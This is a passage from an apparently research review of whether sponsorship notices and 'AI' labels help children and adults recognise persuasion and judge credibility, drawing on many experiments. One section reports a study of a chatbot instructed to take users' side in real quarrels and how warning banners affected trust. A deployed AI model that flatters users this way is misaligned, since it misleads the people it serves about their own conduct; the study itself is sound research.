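- Purely visual notices improved recognition (0.287), and others, such as spoken ones, hardly did (0.019). Only five results came from the others.

Neither the timing of the notice nor how long it stayed on screen had a reliable effect on recognition or understanding. De Pauw and colleagues' finding that a warning works best before the clip may therefore apply mainly to children, or mainly to the clip used in that study.

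Eisend and colleagues found no difference between online and offline media. The effects on recognition and understanding also did not fade over the years as notices became more common. This slightly eases the concern that notices lose their effect as people get used to them, but the comparison is between different people in different years, and nobody in these studies saw hundreds of notices.

The wording of a notice seems to matter a good deal, and so does whether people take it in, judging by the experiments on children and the other evidence. There is less evidence that notices should come first or be repeated. So far, repetition has improved children's memory of the notice but not their understanding of the advert.

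### At home

In the experiments that showed a disclosure as text for ten seconds, only about half of the children and teenagers could recall or identify its content. The proportion is likely to be lower at home, because the experimental conditions were unusually good. In the fish-stick experiment, children watched at school with headphones, after a researcher had asked them to watch and told them that questions would follow. They could not skip ahead or switch to another video.

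Boerman and van Reijmersdal also cut a 26-minute vlog to three and a half minutes, so the notice, the fish sticks and the questions came close together. In the full vlog, a child could read the notice at the start and forget it long before the product appeared.

Asking a child whether a video contained advertising is a strong hint that it might have. Hoek and colleagues argue that questionnaires make children reflect on a video in a way they wouldn't have while watching, and that in daily life children process adverts with very little thought. If so, the questions produce some of the understanding that researchers record. A parent who asked the same question at home would probably do as much good as the disclosure.

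Notices might work better at home than in these experiments, each of which used a single video. A child who saw the same clear notice on every sponsored video for a year might gradually learn which videos tend to carry it and what they have in common. The Austrian children looked at the notice more each time it returned, but that was over three minutes. Over a year, children could just as easily learn to ignore it. None of these experiments followed children for long enough to find out.

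It is also a separate question whether a child who recognises the advertising wants the product any less.

### The letters "AI" as a notice

The EU's standard icon has to be easy to notice and reappear after interruptions, which is close to what the Austrian children saw. It appears on the picture as the video starts. If De Pauw and colleagues are right, a notice on a separate screen before the video may work better for younger children. However, the notice in the Fanta video was also on the picture, and it worked for 14-year-olds.

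The label "AI" is much weaker wording than the toy-advert disclaimer "you have to put it together", and is closer to "PP", the abbreviation for product placement. Adding the word "generated", as the EU's code encourages, would help a teenager more than a seven-year-old. "A computer made this boy" would be plainer and just as easy to print.

In the Fanta experiment, even the plain disclosure told 12- and 13-year-olds only that the YouTuber was paid, and they still needed to be told what the payment was for. An AI label doesn't mention payment, so a child has to work out both that there was a payment and what it was for. The children in the toy video's audience are half the age of those in the experiment.

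If notices work as cues that remind children of what they already know, an "AI" label may not make them think about persuasion. "Contains advertising!" should make a ten-year-old think about adverts, but "AI" should make the same child think about whatever they associate with AI, perhaps a chatbot that helps with homework or a funny picture of a cat.

The success of sponsorship notices is poor evidence that AI labels will help children recognise persuasion. The notices that worked in the vlog experiments referred to advertising or payment, and the younger teenagers also needed to be told the purpose. If a toy company put "AI" in the corner of a video and showed "The toy company paid for this video so that you'll want the toy" before it, nearly all of the benefit would come from the message about payment and purpose.

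Preschoolers might get little from disclosures. The digital experiments included no children under 6, and most of the 6- to 11-year-olds in an Austrian study couldn't explain why cheeseballs appeared in a cartoon, however often they saw the notice. The closest evidence for younger children comes from the 1970s, when separators between television programmes and adverts didn't help.

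## Whether recognising persuasion protects children, and whether it can be taught

A notice on a sponsored video relies on the assumption that a child who knows a toy company made an unboxing video to sell toys will watch it more critically, and so want the toy less, than a child who takes it for fun. Researchers call this the cognitive defence view. In 2009 Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg pointed out in *Do children’s cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* that hardly anyone had tested it, because few researchers had measured both what children understand about adverts and how adverts affect them in the same children.

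Studies conflict on how understanding advertising's intent relates to children's desire for the advertised products. In 1974 Robertson and Rossiter found that children who understood the intent wanted the products less. Zarouali and colleagues list two studies from the 1980s that found the opposite, and others that found no link.

### Teenagers who know what adverts are for

If knowledge protects children, adverts should influence young children most and teenagers least, because teenagers know far more about advertising. Livingstone and Helsper (2006) reviewed research on food advertising and advertising literacy, and found that adverts influenced teenagers too, despite their greater literacy. Their explanation was that persuasion works differently at different ages. A jingle or a famous face may be enough for a young child, while a teenager is more likely to respond to a good argument.

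This is a problem for the cognitive defence view but doesn't refute it, because teenagers differ from younger children in many ways besides advertising literacy. They have more money to spend, for example, and may care more about what their friends own. A better test compares children of about the same age who understand advertising to different degrees.

Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg studied 296 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 to see whether the link between seeing advertising and wanting advertised products was weaker among those who understood advertising better. They asked how often the children watched six programmes surrounded by a lot of advertising, and how often they wanted products such as toys, food and computer games when they saw them advertised. Children who saw more advertising wanted more, and exposure accounted for about 10% of the differences in how much they wanted.

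Neither recognising adverts nor knowing that they are meant to sell affected the link. Understanding persuasive intent (that an advert is trying to make you like something) weakened it only for children aged 10 to 12. Among the younger children it strengthened the link, so those who understood persuasive intent seemed to be more susceptible to advertising. The researchers suggest that children who know a lot about adverts take in their content more easily, and that children under 10 don't yet use this knowledge to argue against the adverts.

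The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds. The children judged 5.5 out of 6 clips correctly on average, so the survey included very few who couldn't recognise adverts and can't show how much worse off such children would be. Yes was the right answer to every question about persuasive intent, such as "Does this commercial want you to like" the product, so a child who said yes to everything got full marks. The researchers also tested seven ways age or knowledge might change the link, and only one passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if none were real, the chance of at least one passing would be roughly 30%.

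### The 2022 review

The largest review of the question, *Advertising and Young People’s Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, *Pediatrics*, 2022), covers 38 articles published since 2010 on people aged 6 to 17. Most of the adverts studied were for unhealthy products such as sugary cereal, fast food and e-cigarettes.

The reviewers combined the results of nine of the studies, which compared children who had seen an advert with children who had seen none or an unrelated one. The adverts improved children's opinion of the brand or product by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average child who saw the advert would like the product more than about 65% of those who didn't. The results varied a lot between studies, but the effect was positive both for children up to 12 and for teenagers.

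The review's evidence on teenagers is narrow. Five of its seven teenager-only studies were about e-cigarettes, and two of those five may have used the same 3,665 people. Teenagers may respond differently to advertising for toys, games or trainers. *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, a 2026 study from Taiwan, adds that there is particularly little research on 16- to 18-year-olds.

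Seven studies in the review tested whether children who understood advertising better were less influenced by it. Five found no sign of this and two found some. Packer and colleagues conclude that understanding does not protect children. That is probably too strong, because counting studies this way treats an experiment too small to detect a modest benefit as evidence that there is none. Only one of the seven, an experiment in which 98 Dutch teenagers played a pizza-making game with or without a brand in it, had a low risk of bias. Those who recognised the commercial purpose liked the brand as much as the others did. But the branded game hadn't improved players' opinion of the brand, so there was no influence for that knowledge to reduce.

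Two studies in the review suggest how recognising persuasion might protect children. In 2014 Verhellen and colleagues tested 125 Belgian children aged 11 to 14 with adverts for ice lollies. Children without persuasion knowledge came to like the brand more than those with it. Tarabashkina and colleagues showed 175 Australian children aged 7 to 13 pop-up adverts for a cookie while they searched the internet. Those who understood that the adverts were meant to persuade them were less keen on the cookie, but only if they also thought it was unhealthy.

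The Australian result suggests that knowing about persuasion helps a child who already has a reason to resist. A child watching a toy being unboxed usually has no such reason, because the toy looks fun and a parent would pay for it.

### Why the knowledge goes unused

*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* gives the best-known explanation of why recognising persuasion may not protect children, which is that they rarely use what they know about advertising while an advert is entertaining them. Even if something reminds them of it, they still have to want to think about the advert and hold back their excitement for long enough to do so.

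Holding back depends on executive function, the mental abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions. One of these is inhibitory control, the ability to stop an automatic response. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility*, describe its role as a "stop-and-think" response, in which the child turns away from the exciting part of the advert and reconsiders wanting the product. The first signs of inhibitory control appear before age 4, and it keeps improving until early adulthood.

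Hoek and colleagues tested this on 48 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. The children watched television adverts in one session and a children's news broadcast in another, a week apart. The researchers used computer tasks rather than relying only on questions. One task measured how strongly the clips had brought advertising to mind. Another measured inhibitory control by having children respond to some signals and hold back on others. A third, done with a joystick, measured whether the children were drawn towards the advertised products.

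When children thought about advertising, those with weak inhibitory control were drawn more strongly to the products, while those with strong control were drawn less strongly. On this evidence, bringing advertising to mind helps only children who can also stop and think, and could backfire for the rest.

The experiment was small, though, and when the researchers asked the children whether they wanted the products, neither their inhibitory control nor their thoughts about advertising affected their answers. It isn't clear which measure better predicts what a child asks for in a shop. The joystick may measure an impulse that fades within seconds, and children who are asked directly may say what they think an adult wants to hear.

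Adults also give in to adverts that they recognise as adverts. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg say that most adults would admit this, and that companies wouldn't spend so much on advertising if knowing its purpose made people immune.

### Whether distrust works better

Disliking or distrusting adverts takes less effort than reasoning about them, so it might protect even a child who doesn't stop to think. The evidence that such attitudes protect children is more consistent than the evidence that knowledge does. Hoek and colleagues summarise earlier studies that measured what children thought while watching an advert and how far it influenced them. In most of these studies, children who thought more about the advert's purpose were influenced more, while those who were more critical of it were influenced less. But almost all this work used questionnaires, and a child who already dislikes a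 product may be harsher about its advert, which would produce the same pattern.

An experiment can avoid this problem by making some children more critical. Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) tried this in *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* with 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10. The children watched part of a popular series, then an advert for Nutella. Before the advert, Olec, a friendly monster familiar from the channel, gave some of them a written and spoken warning.

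One version of the warning was about the advert's purpose ("commercials want you to like and buy their products"). The other was about honesty ("commercials are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue"). Half of the warned children also saw Olec wave a red flag in the corner of the screen during the advert, as a reminder. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 4.

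| Warning | Sceptical of the advert | Knew it was meant to sell | Knew it was meant to make them like the spread | Wanted the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 3.27 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Purpose | 2.06 | 3.24 | 3.25 | 2.76 |
| Purpose, with flag | 2.46 | 3.60 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Honesty | 2.76 | 3.66 | 3.07 | 2.60 |
| Honesty, with flag | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.68 |

The honesty warning made children clearly more sceptical, and children who were more sceptical wanted the spread less. None of the warnings reliably made children more aware of the advert's purpose, even the one that stated it. The flag had no reliable effect.

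It is less clear whether the honesty warning made children want the spread less. Every group that received a warning wanted it a little less than the group that didn't, but the differences across all five groups were not statistically significant. When all the children who got the honesty warning were compared only with those who got no warning, they wanted the spread less by nearly half a standard deviation. Scepticism accounted for about half of that difference. With around 30 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or overstated one.

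The measure of scepticism is also flawed because one of its questions was whether the advert "tells things that are untrue", which is almost exactly what Olec had just told the children. Some of them may have been repeating it. The researchers asked straight after the advert and didn't follow up, so nobody knows whether the distrust lasted. They also couldn't offer the children a choice of real food, because the schools didn't allow unhealthy food in the classroom.

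Still, this is the best evidence that a notice can get a child to resist an advert. The warning may also have been unfair, because it gave the children no reason to think this particular advert was dishonest. A child who learns to distrust all adverts can be put off a good product as easily as a bad one, and isn't making a better-informed choice.

An AI label might put some children off in the same way, if they have learned that "AI" means fake. But they would then distrust every labelled video, whether or not it was selling something.

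### Lessons about advertising

If children don't use what they know, schools could teach them more, or teach them to use it. Rozendaal and colleagues, in their 2009 survey article, cite five studies published between 1980 and 2003 in which lessons strengthened young people's ability to understand and question advertising. In the most recent, Hobbs and Frost followed American 16- and 17-year-olds whose English course included a year of analysing media. The students became better than a comparison group at identifying a message's purpose and audience. Hobbs and Frost measured analytical skills, so their results don't show whether the course changed what the students bought.

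One of the five comes close to testing lessons together with a disclosure. In 1988 Brucks, Armstrong and Goldberg showed nine- and ten-year-olds either educational films about advertising techniques or unrelated films. A few days later the children watched some adverts, and half of them took a short quiz about advertising just beforehand to remind them of the subject. The educational films helped children argue against the adverts mainly when they had also taken the quiz. This suggests that children may not use what a lesson taught them unless something reminds them of it. But the researchers counted the children's objections, and a child who objects to an advert may still want the product.

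Later work has begun to test lessons after a delay. In 2017 De Jans, Hudders and Cauberghe compared the immediate and delayed effects of a lesson about product placement. Hoek and colleagues count this among the studies in which children who used their knowledge more were influenced less. That is encouraging, especially because product placement is hard to spot, but a study of one lesson on one format provides little evidence about whether a child would recognise an unboxing video a year later.

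According to CCAM, a University of Amsterdam research centre that studies children and media, Esther Rozendaal's doctoral thesis there similarly concluded that improving children's advertising literacy is not enough, and that they also need help using it as a defence. Lessons could provide this help by having children practise on real adverts as they watch them, instead of describing advertising in general.

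Packer and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think that showing children fewer adverts would probably protect them better than lessons or notices, and they point out that the food and drink industry often suggests media literacy programmes in place of stricter rules. They may well be right, but their review left out studies of training or disclosures. They infer that lessons won't help much from the finding that children who happen to understand advertising better aren't clearly better protected. A lesson could still work by changing children's attitudes or giving them practice in stopping to think.

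Parents can also teach children about persuasion. In the 2009 Dutch survey, children whose parents more often told them, for example, that adverts are there to sell or aren't always truthful wanted advertised products slightly less. The difference was small, and these parents may also have bought fewer toys or been stricter about television, which could explain it. But these conversations are free and happen at home, where children watch most adverts.

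Zarouali and colleagues suggest teaching preschoolers to notice what an advert makes them feel. Researchers could then watch the children's faces during an advert to see whether they still show the excitement the advertiser intended. This would be a better test than an interview for a four-year-old, who may be able to calm down before being able to explain why. Zarouali and colleagues know of no study that has measured such skills in children so young.

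### Lessons about AI and deepfakes

Schools have also begun to teach about AI-generated content. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, evaluated one-day workshops at three government schools in New South Wales. The students, aged 12 to 17, filled in one survey in the morning and another at the end of the day. The researchers analysed 205 surveys from before the workshops and 163 from after.

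In the first survey, 82.4% of these students said they had seen a deepfake, 18.5% had shared one and 7.3% had made one. About half knew how to report a deepfake, but only 34.1% were confident they would know what to do if they were the subject of one.

After the workshop, students rated their knowledge of AI considerably higher and felt more confident about using it. They also got better at recognising where companies use AI. The proportion who thought Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and for Spotify from 60.5% to 76.7%. The proportions who ticked the microwave (10.2% before, 11.0% after) and the calculator (28.8% and 30.1%) barely changed, so students hadn't simply started to call everything AI. This improvement in recognising AI is the most convincing result in the study because it doesn't depend on students judging their own knowledge.

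The other gains are harder to interpret. The study had no comparison group. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each student's answers from before and after. Another 35 students never handed in the second survey, and if they were the least interested, the average would have risen without anyone learning anything. Staff from the programme that ran the workshops also collected the surveys, and some students may have answered to please them.

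More importantly for labels, Bergh and colleagues didn't test whether students could tell a deepfake from a real video, or whether they would share fewer deepfakes. A survey on the same afternoon couldn't have detected a change in sharing. Students took either the lessons on safety and misinformation, which covered deepfakes and recognising AI content, or one on careers, depending on their school's timetable. The results combine both groups, so some students in the second survey hadn't taken the lessons most relevant to recognising AI content.

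For younger children, there are teaching proposals but little evidence that they work. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Wilson, McDonald Harris and Wilson (2026) recommend that teachers help children tell real images from AI-generated ones through hands-on exploration, visual clues, source checking and guided reflection. The paper doesn't report a test of whether this works.

The visual clues taught in such lessons will probably go out of date first. A child who learns to look for waxy skin or a badly drawn thumb will have trouble once video generators stop making those mistakes, and may take a flawless video for a real one. Checking who published a video should stay useful for longer, and it leads to the question of why they made it. A six-year-old can't do much checking alone, but a teacher could do it with a whole class, using the toy video as the example.

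## What AI labels do to adults who understand them

Most adults can already read the words "AI-generated" and know roughly what they mean, which is what teachers who run lessons about AI want children to learn. Adults are therefore close to the best case for labels. Researchers also paid most of the participants in the experiments below, and usually excluded anyone who failed an attention check. If a label does little for these people, it probably won't do much for a six-year-old. The comparison isn't perfect, because an adult who has already guessed that AI made something has less to learn from a label than a child who was fooled.

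Researchers have measured four different outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the others:

- awareness, meaning whether people know that AI made the content
- credibility, meaning whether they believe what it shows or claims
- persuasion, meaning whether it changes their opinion
- behaviour, such as sharing a post, clicking on an advert or signing up for a newsletter.

### Whether people take the label in

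Nearly everyone who talked to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's labelled chatbot remembered the label, but they had seen it on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout. Labels online are usually smaller. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested a more typical label on 2,870 UK adults. All read the same real article about protests in California. Some saw the news agency's photograph, with or without a credit. Others saw an AI-generated copy of the same scene, with or without the caption "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)". The researchers then asked participants whether the image was AI-generated.

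Among people who saw the AI image, 51.6% said yes when it had its caption and 45.8% when it did not. For the real photograph, 47.2% said yes without the agency's credit and 42.9% with it. Participants hadn't rushed, since the average reader spent more than 90 seconds on the page.

The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so many people were probably guessing. If readers who missed the caption answered the same way as readers who never had one, only about one in nine learned anything from it. Some may have read it and forgotten it a minute later.

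### Labels on arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a label weakens an argument. In July 2024 the researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a policy expert wrote it, and told the third nothing about the author. People rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading.

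The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and adding an AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Yet 92% of the people who saw either label believed it. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

People told that a human expert had written the message moved about a point further than those told that an AI had, a difference that could be due to chance. When Gallegos and colleagues left out everyone who disbelieved the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So a message labelled as AI-written may be slightly less persuasive than one labelled as human-written. But in real life the alternative to an AI label is no label, and compared with no label the effect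 was close to zero.

Two features of the experiment made a null result more likely. The label called the AI an "expert", which the EU's icon doesn't. The messages also relied on facts and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues think people find such arguments credible whoever wrote them. They expect a label to matter more if AI writes in a personal, human-sounding style. That could apply to the toy video, which persuades through a boy's delight instead of an argument.

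Two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out any effect of a plain AI label on their chatbot's persuasiveness larger than 3.7 points. In follow-up questions, people who had been told the chatbot's purpose reported arguing back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot as colder, though they were not clearly angrier. Friestad and Wright's model predicts much of this when someone recognises a tactic. The plain label did not produce these reactions.

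A warning about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always help, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk about a real quarrel in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and a third added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

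The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise.

Disclosing a purpose halved one chatbot's influence, but warning about flattery did not reduce the other's. One likely reason is that the first notice was more specific. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the exact position that the chatbot would argue for, so people could recognise each argument as it arrived. Ibrahim and colleagues warned only that the chatbot "may" flatter, and they suggest that people readily accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves. People in a quarrel also want to hear that they were right, whereas probably few of the British participants strongly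 wanted a particular policy. A child who already wants the toy is probably more like the people in the quarrel.

### Labels on pictures

Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared process labels, which describe how content was made ("AI-generated"), with harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post.

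In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. The average person who saw it was less convinced than about 56% of those who saw no label, where 50% would mean no effect. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations (about 61%), and a "False" label had a similar effect. In the second experiment, a label saying that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations (about 63%). Combining the two statements lowered belief no more than their separate effects would suggest.

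The labels had modest effects, and all the labelled pictures were fake. The label was a small banner below the picture, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first, so a more prominent label might work better.

It is less clear than these figures suggest that a harm label works better than a process label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with pictures that AI had generated or altered, and asked whether the events had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. The researchers think people treat any label as a general sign to be careful and don't attend much to its wording. But the small print on their "Misleading" label also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared an AI label with an AI label plus a warning.

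Some differences in wording seem to matter. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted".

A harm label also requires somebody to judge that the content is misleading. A toy company won't say this about its own advert, and a platform would have to examine every video. A notice about a video's purpose states what the maker wants, which makes it different from both process labels and harm labels. The company can supply it without admitting to deception. Of the experiments in this section, only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's tested such a notice.

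A label may also change how people respond to a face. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, the brain's usual early emotional response to it largely disappeared, but their response to angry faces didn't change.

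Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and some of those labels were wrong. The brain responses they measured didn't differ between real and AI faces. Labels did attract early attention, and a wrong label seemed to make people reassess the face, but the emotional response was the same with or without a label. With only 30 people, the study may have missed a small change. It remains unclear whether an adult who reads "AI" on the toy video would feel less of the boy's excitement or only think differently about it afterwards.

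### Treating "AI" as "false"

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading pictures, so any extra doubt counted as an improvement. Testing whether labels help people tell truth from falsehood requires true claims as well. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) included both true and false claims in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated picture.

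The researchers wanted to know how people use labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about labelled ones, which should improve their judgements either way. Or people might simply take "AI-generated" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true".

The results fit the last explanation best. With labels, people were slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI pictures (84.9% correct, against 82.1% when the picture had no label). But they also believed fewer true claims that came with AI pictures and more false claims that came with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, although the difference was only just statistically significant. People still relied on the labels when the researchers deliberately got a third of them wrong.

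Half the AI pictures in the experiment came with true claims, so the label did not indicate whether a claim was true. In a real feed, taking "AI" to mean "false" could work better or worse, depending on how many labelled posts are deceptive. It might work fairly well for photographs of breaking news, but it would work badly for children's videos, where an AI-made alphabet song can be accurate.

People seem to make a similar mistake with written news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a 2026 paper, reviews research in which people thought headlines were less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers apparently took the label to mean that no human had been involved. One of Adena and colleagues' participants similarly concluded from the picture's caption that AI had written the whole article.

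*Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang's study of 433 people in China, found that an AI label made accurate posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. Participants rated eight posts about health and food, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. A random selection carried the red notice "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

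Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. They add that people in China tend to be more optimistic about AI than people in the West. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily.

A simpler explanation may be that the notice made readers less sure of their judgement. The researchers had selected accurate posts that people in a pilot test found credible, and false posts that they found doubtful, so less certain readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale. None of the other experiments here found that a label made false content more believable, so the result needs repeating with more than eight posts.

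### Posts without a label

When some posts carry an "AI" label, people may assume the rest are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, after a similar finding about fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to look for the same effect with AI labels. Each person in the two label groups saw six AI pictures, only three of which had labels. The labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 9 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 2.

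That rise need not be harmful. For the real photographs it was 2.4 points, so people became slightly more confident in pictures they should have trusted. For the unlabelled AI pictures it was only 1.1 points and could be chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the two differ. But labels did have a clearly harmful effect in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, where participants believed more false claims with human-made pictures when other posts carried labels. Altay and Gilardi, who studied headlines in 2024, found no such effect.

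How much this matters depends on how many AI posts go unlabelled. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarises a recent audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI markers received a label. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

Combining the German figures with the audit gives a rough estimate of how labels affect average belief in fakes. If a third of fakes have a label and lose 9.1 points of belief each, while the other two-thirds gain 1.9, average belief falls by just under 2 points, compared with 9 if every fake had a label. If platforms labelled fewer than about one fake in six, labels would slightly raise belief in fakes overall. The estimate assumes that the effect on unlabelled pictures stays the same however many labels people see, which nobody has tested.

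Even with better detection, a parent used to seeing "AI" labels on videos of synthetic children might find a sponsored video with a real child more trustworthy, although it is just as much an advert.

Labelling genuine content may help. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when true headlines carried a "Verified" mark. YouTube has begun to show "Captured with a camera" in the description of videos whose metadata confirms it, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues think is promising. On a sponsored toy video, though, that notice would be accurate and would make the advert look more honest.

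### Sharing, clicking and subscribing

Labels that lower belief in a post don't necessarily change what people do with it. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", made people less willing to share. People may share a picture because it is funny or striking, even if they know AI made it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

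Adena and colleagues tested a choice closer to real behaviour by letting readers request a weekly newsletter from The Conversation, the news site that had published the article. About 37% did so, whether they saw a real picture, an AI-generated picture with a caption, or an AI-generated picture without one. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, and rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy, even when the picture was real.

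That gap is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers assigned the pictures at random but couldn't assign what people believed about them. Someone who already distrusts the news may be more likely both to suspect AI and to refuse a newsletter. Still, the gap would explain why the caption had so little effect on sign-ups, since the caption changed few people's beliefs.

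Some evidence from real platforms is more negative. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) cites research showing that AI labels reduced engagement with posts on TikTok. In the paper's own LinkedIn data, AI writing is associated with more engagement. The platforms and formats differ, but TikTok users may have been reacting more to the label than to the content.

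MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade article about advertising research, reports that disclosing AI use in adverts cut the proportion of people who clicked on them by 2.23 percentage points. That would be a big drop, since most people never click on an online advert. Viewers saw the adverts as low-effort and assumed the product was poor too. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advert emphasised machine efficiency.

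This is the best evidence here that an "AI" label could reduce sales from the toy video. But the effect has little to do with recognising persuasion. People thought less of the product because the advert seemed cheaply made, and a company could avoid this by hiring a real child.

### Why the results differ

The table shows what a plain AI label did in each of the main experiments.

| Experiment | People | What carried the label | Credibility | Opinion or behaviour |
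|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | Written arguments for a policy | No clear change | No change in opinion or willingness to share |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 UK adults | A chatbot arguing for a policy | No more sense of manipulation | No change in opinion |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 adults | A flattering chatbot | No change in trust | No change in willingness to apologise |
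| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579 Americans | Misleading AI pictures | Lower | No clear change in willingness to share |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Germans | AI pictures in news-style posts | Lower | Not measured |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | AI pictures with true or false claims | Lower for both | Not measured |
| Lin and Zhang | 433 people in China | Posts about health and food | Lower for true posts, higher for false ones | Not measured |
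| Adena and colleagues | 2,870 UK adults | An AI picture in a news article | News site rated slightly lower than with a credited photograph | No change in newsletter sign-ups |

Most of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different outcomes. The studies that found no effect mainly measured opinions and intentions, while those that found one mainly measured whether people believed a picture or a post. Consumer research also suggests a small average effect that varies widely. In one pooled analysis, responses to content with AI labels averaged about 0.2 standard deviations below responses to content without them, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong negative effect to a strong positive one.

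The type of content probably explains much of the rest. A photograph is evidence that something happened, but not if AI made it. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons, and learning who wrote them doesn't make them better or worse. Headlines are closer to photographs because they give no reasons, so the reader has to trust whoever wrote them.

The toy video combines both. An adult who knows that the boy isn't real can discount his gasp. But the lights, the colours and the surprise in the box would appeal to viewers even if everyone knew that a computer had drawn them. A label that worked perfectly would therefore counter only part of the video's influence.

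Labels also have less effect when people already know the information on them, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 31% of people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message. A label should matter most when content is realistic enough to fool people, the case the EU's deep fake rule covers.

None of the experiments in the table used video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of the videos they watched. People couldn't tell which videos were fake, so they became just as sceptical of the genuine ones.

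### Informing people as an end in itself

Defenders of labels can reply that most of these experiments hold labels to the wrong standard. Wittenberg and colleagues argue similarly that if a label is meant to explain how a picture was made without discouraging people from sharing it, it succeeds when it changes beliefs but not behaviour. Their participants said AI labels helped them understand how the content was made more than the labels "False" or "Misleading" did. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels may help people choose what to read or watch, which their experiment didn't measure.

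In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against them. In earlier discussion groups, 18 people from the United States and the EU raised many problems with labels, including dishonest uploaders and platforms that might abuse their power, but most still wanted them. Some thought labels would be especially useful for older relatives.

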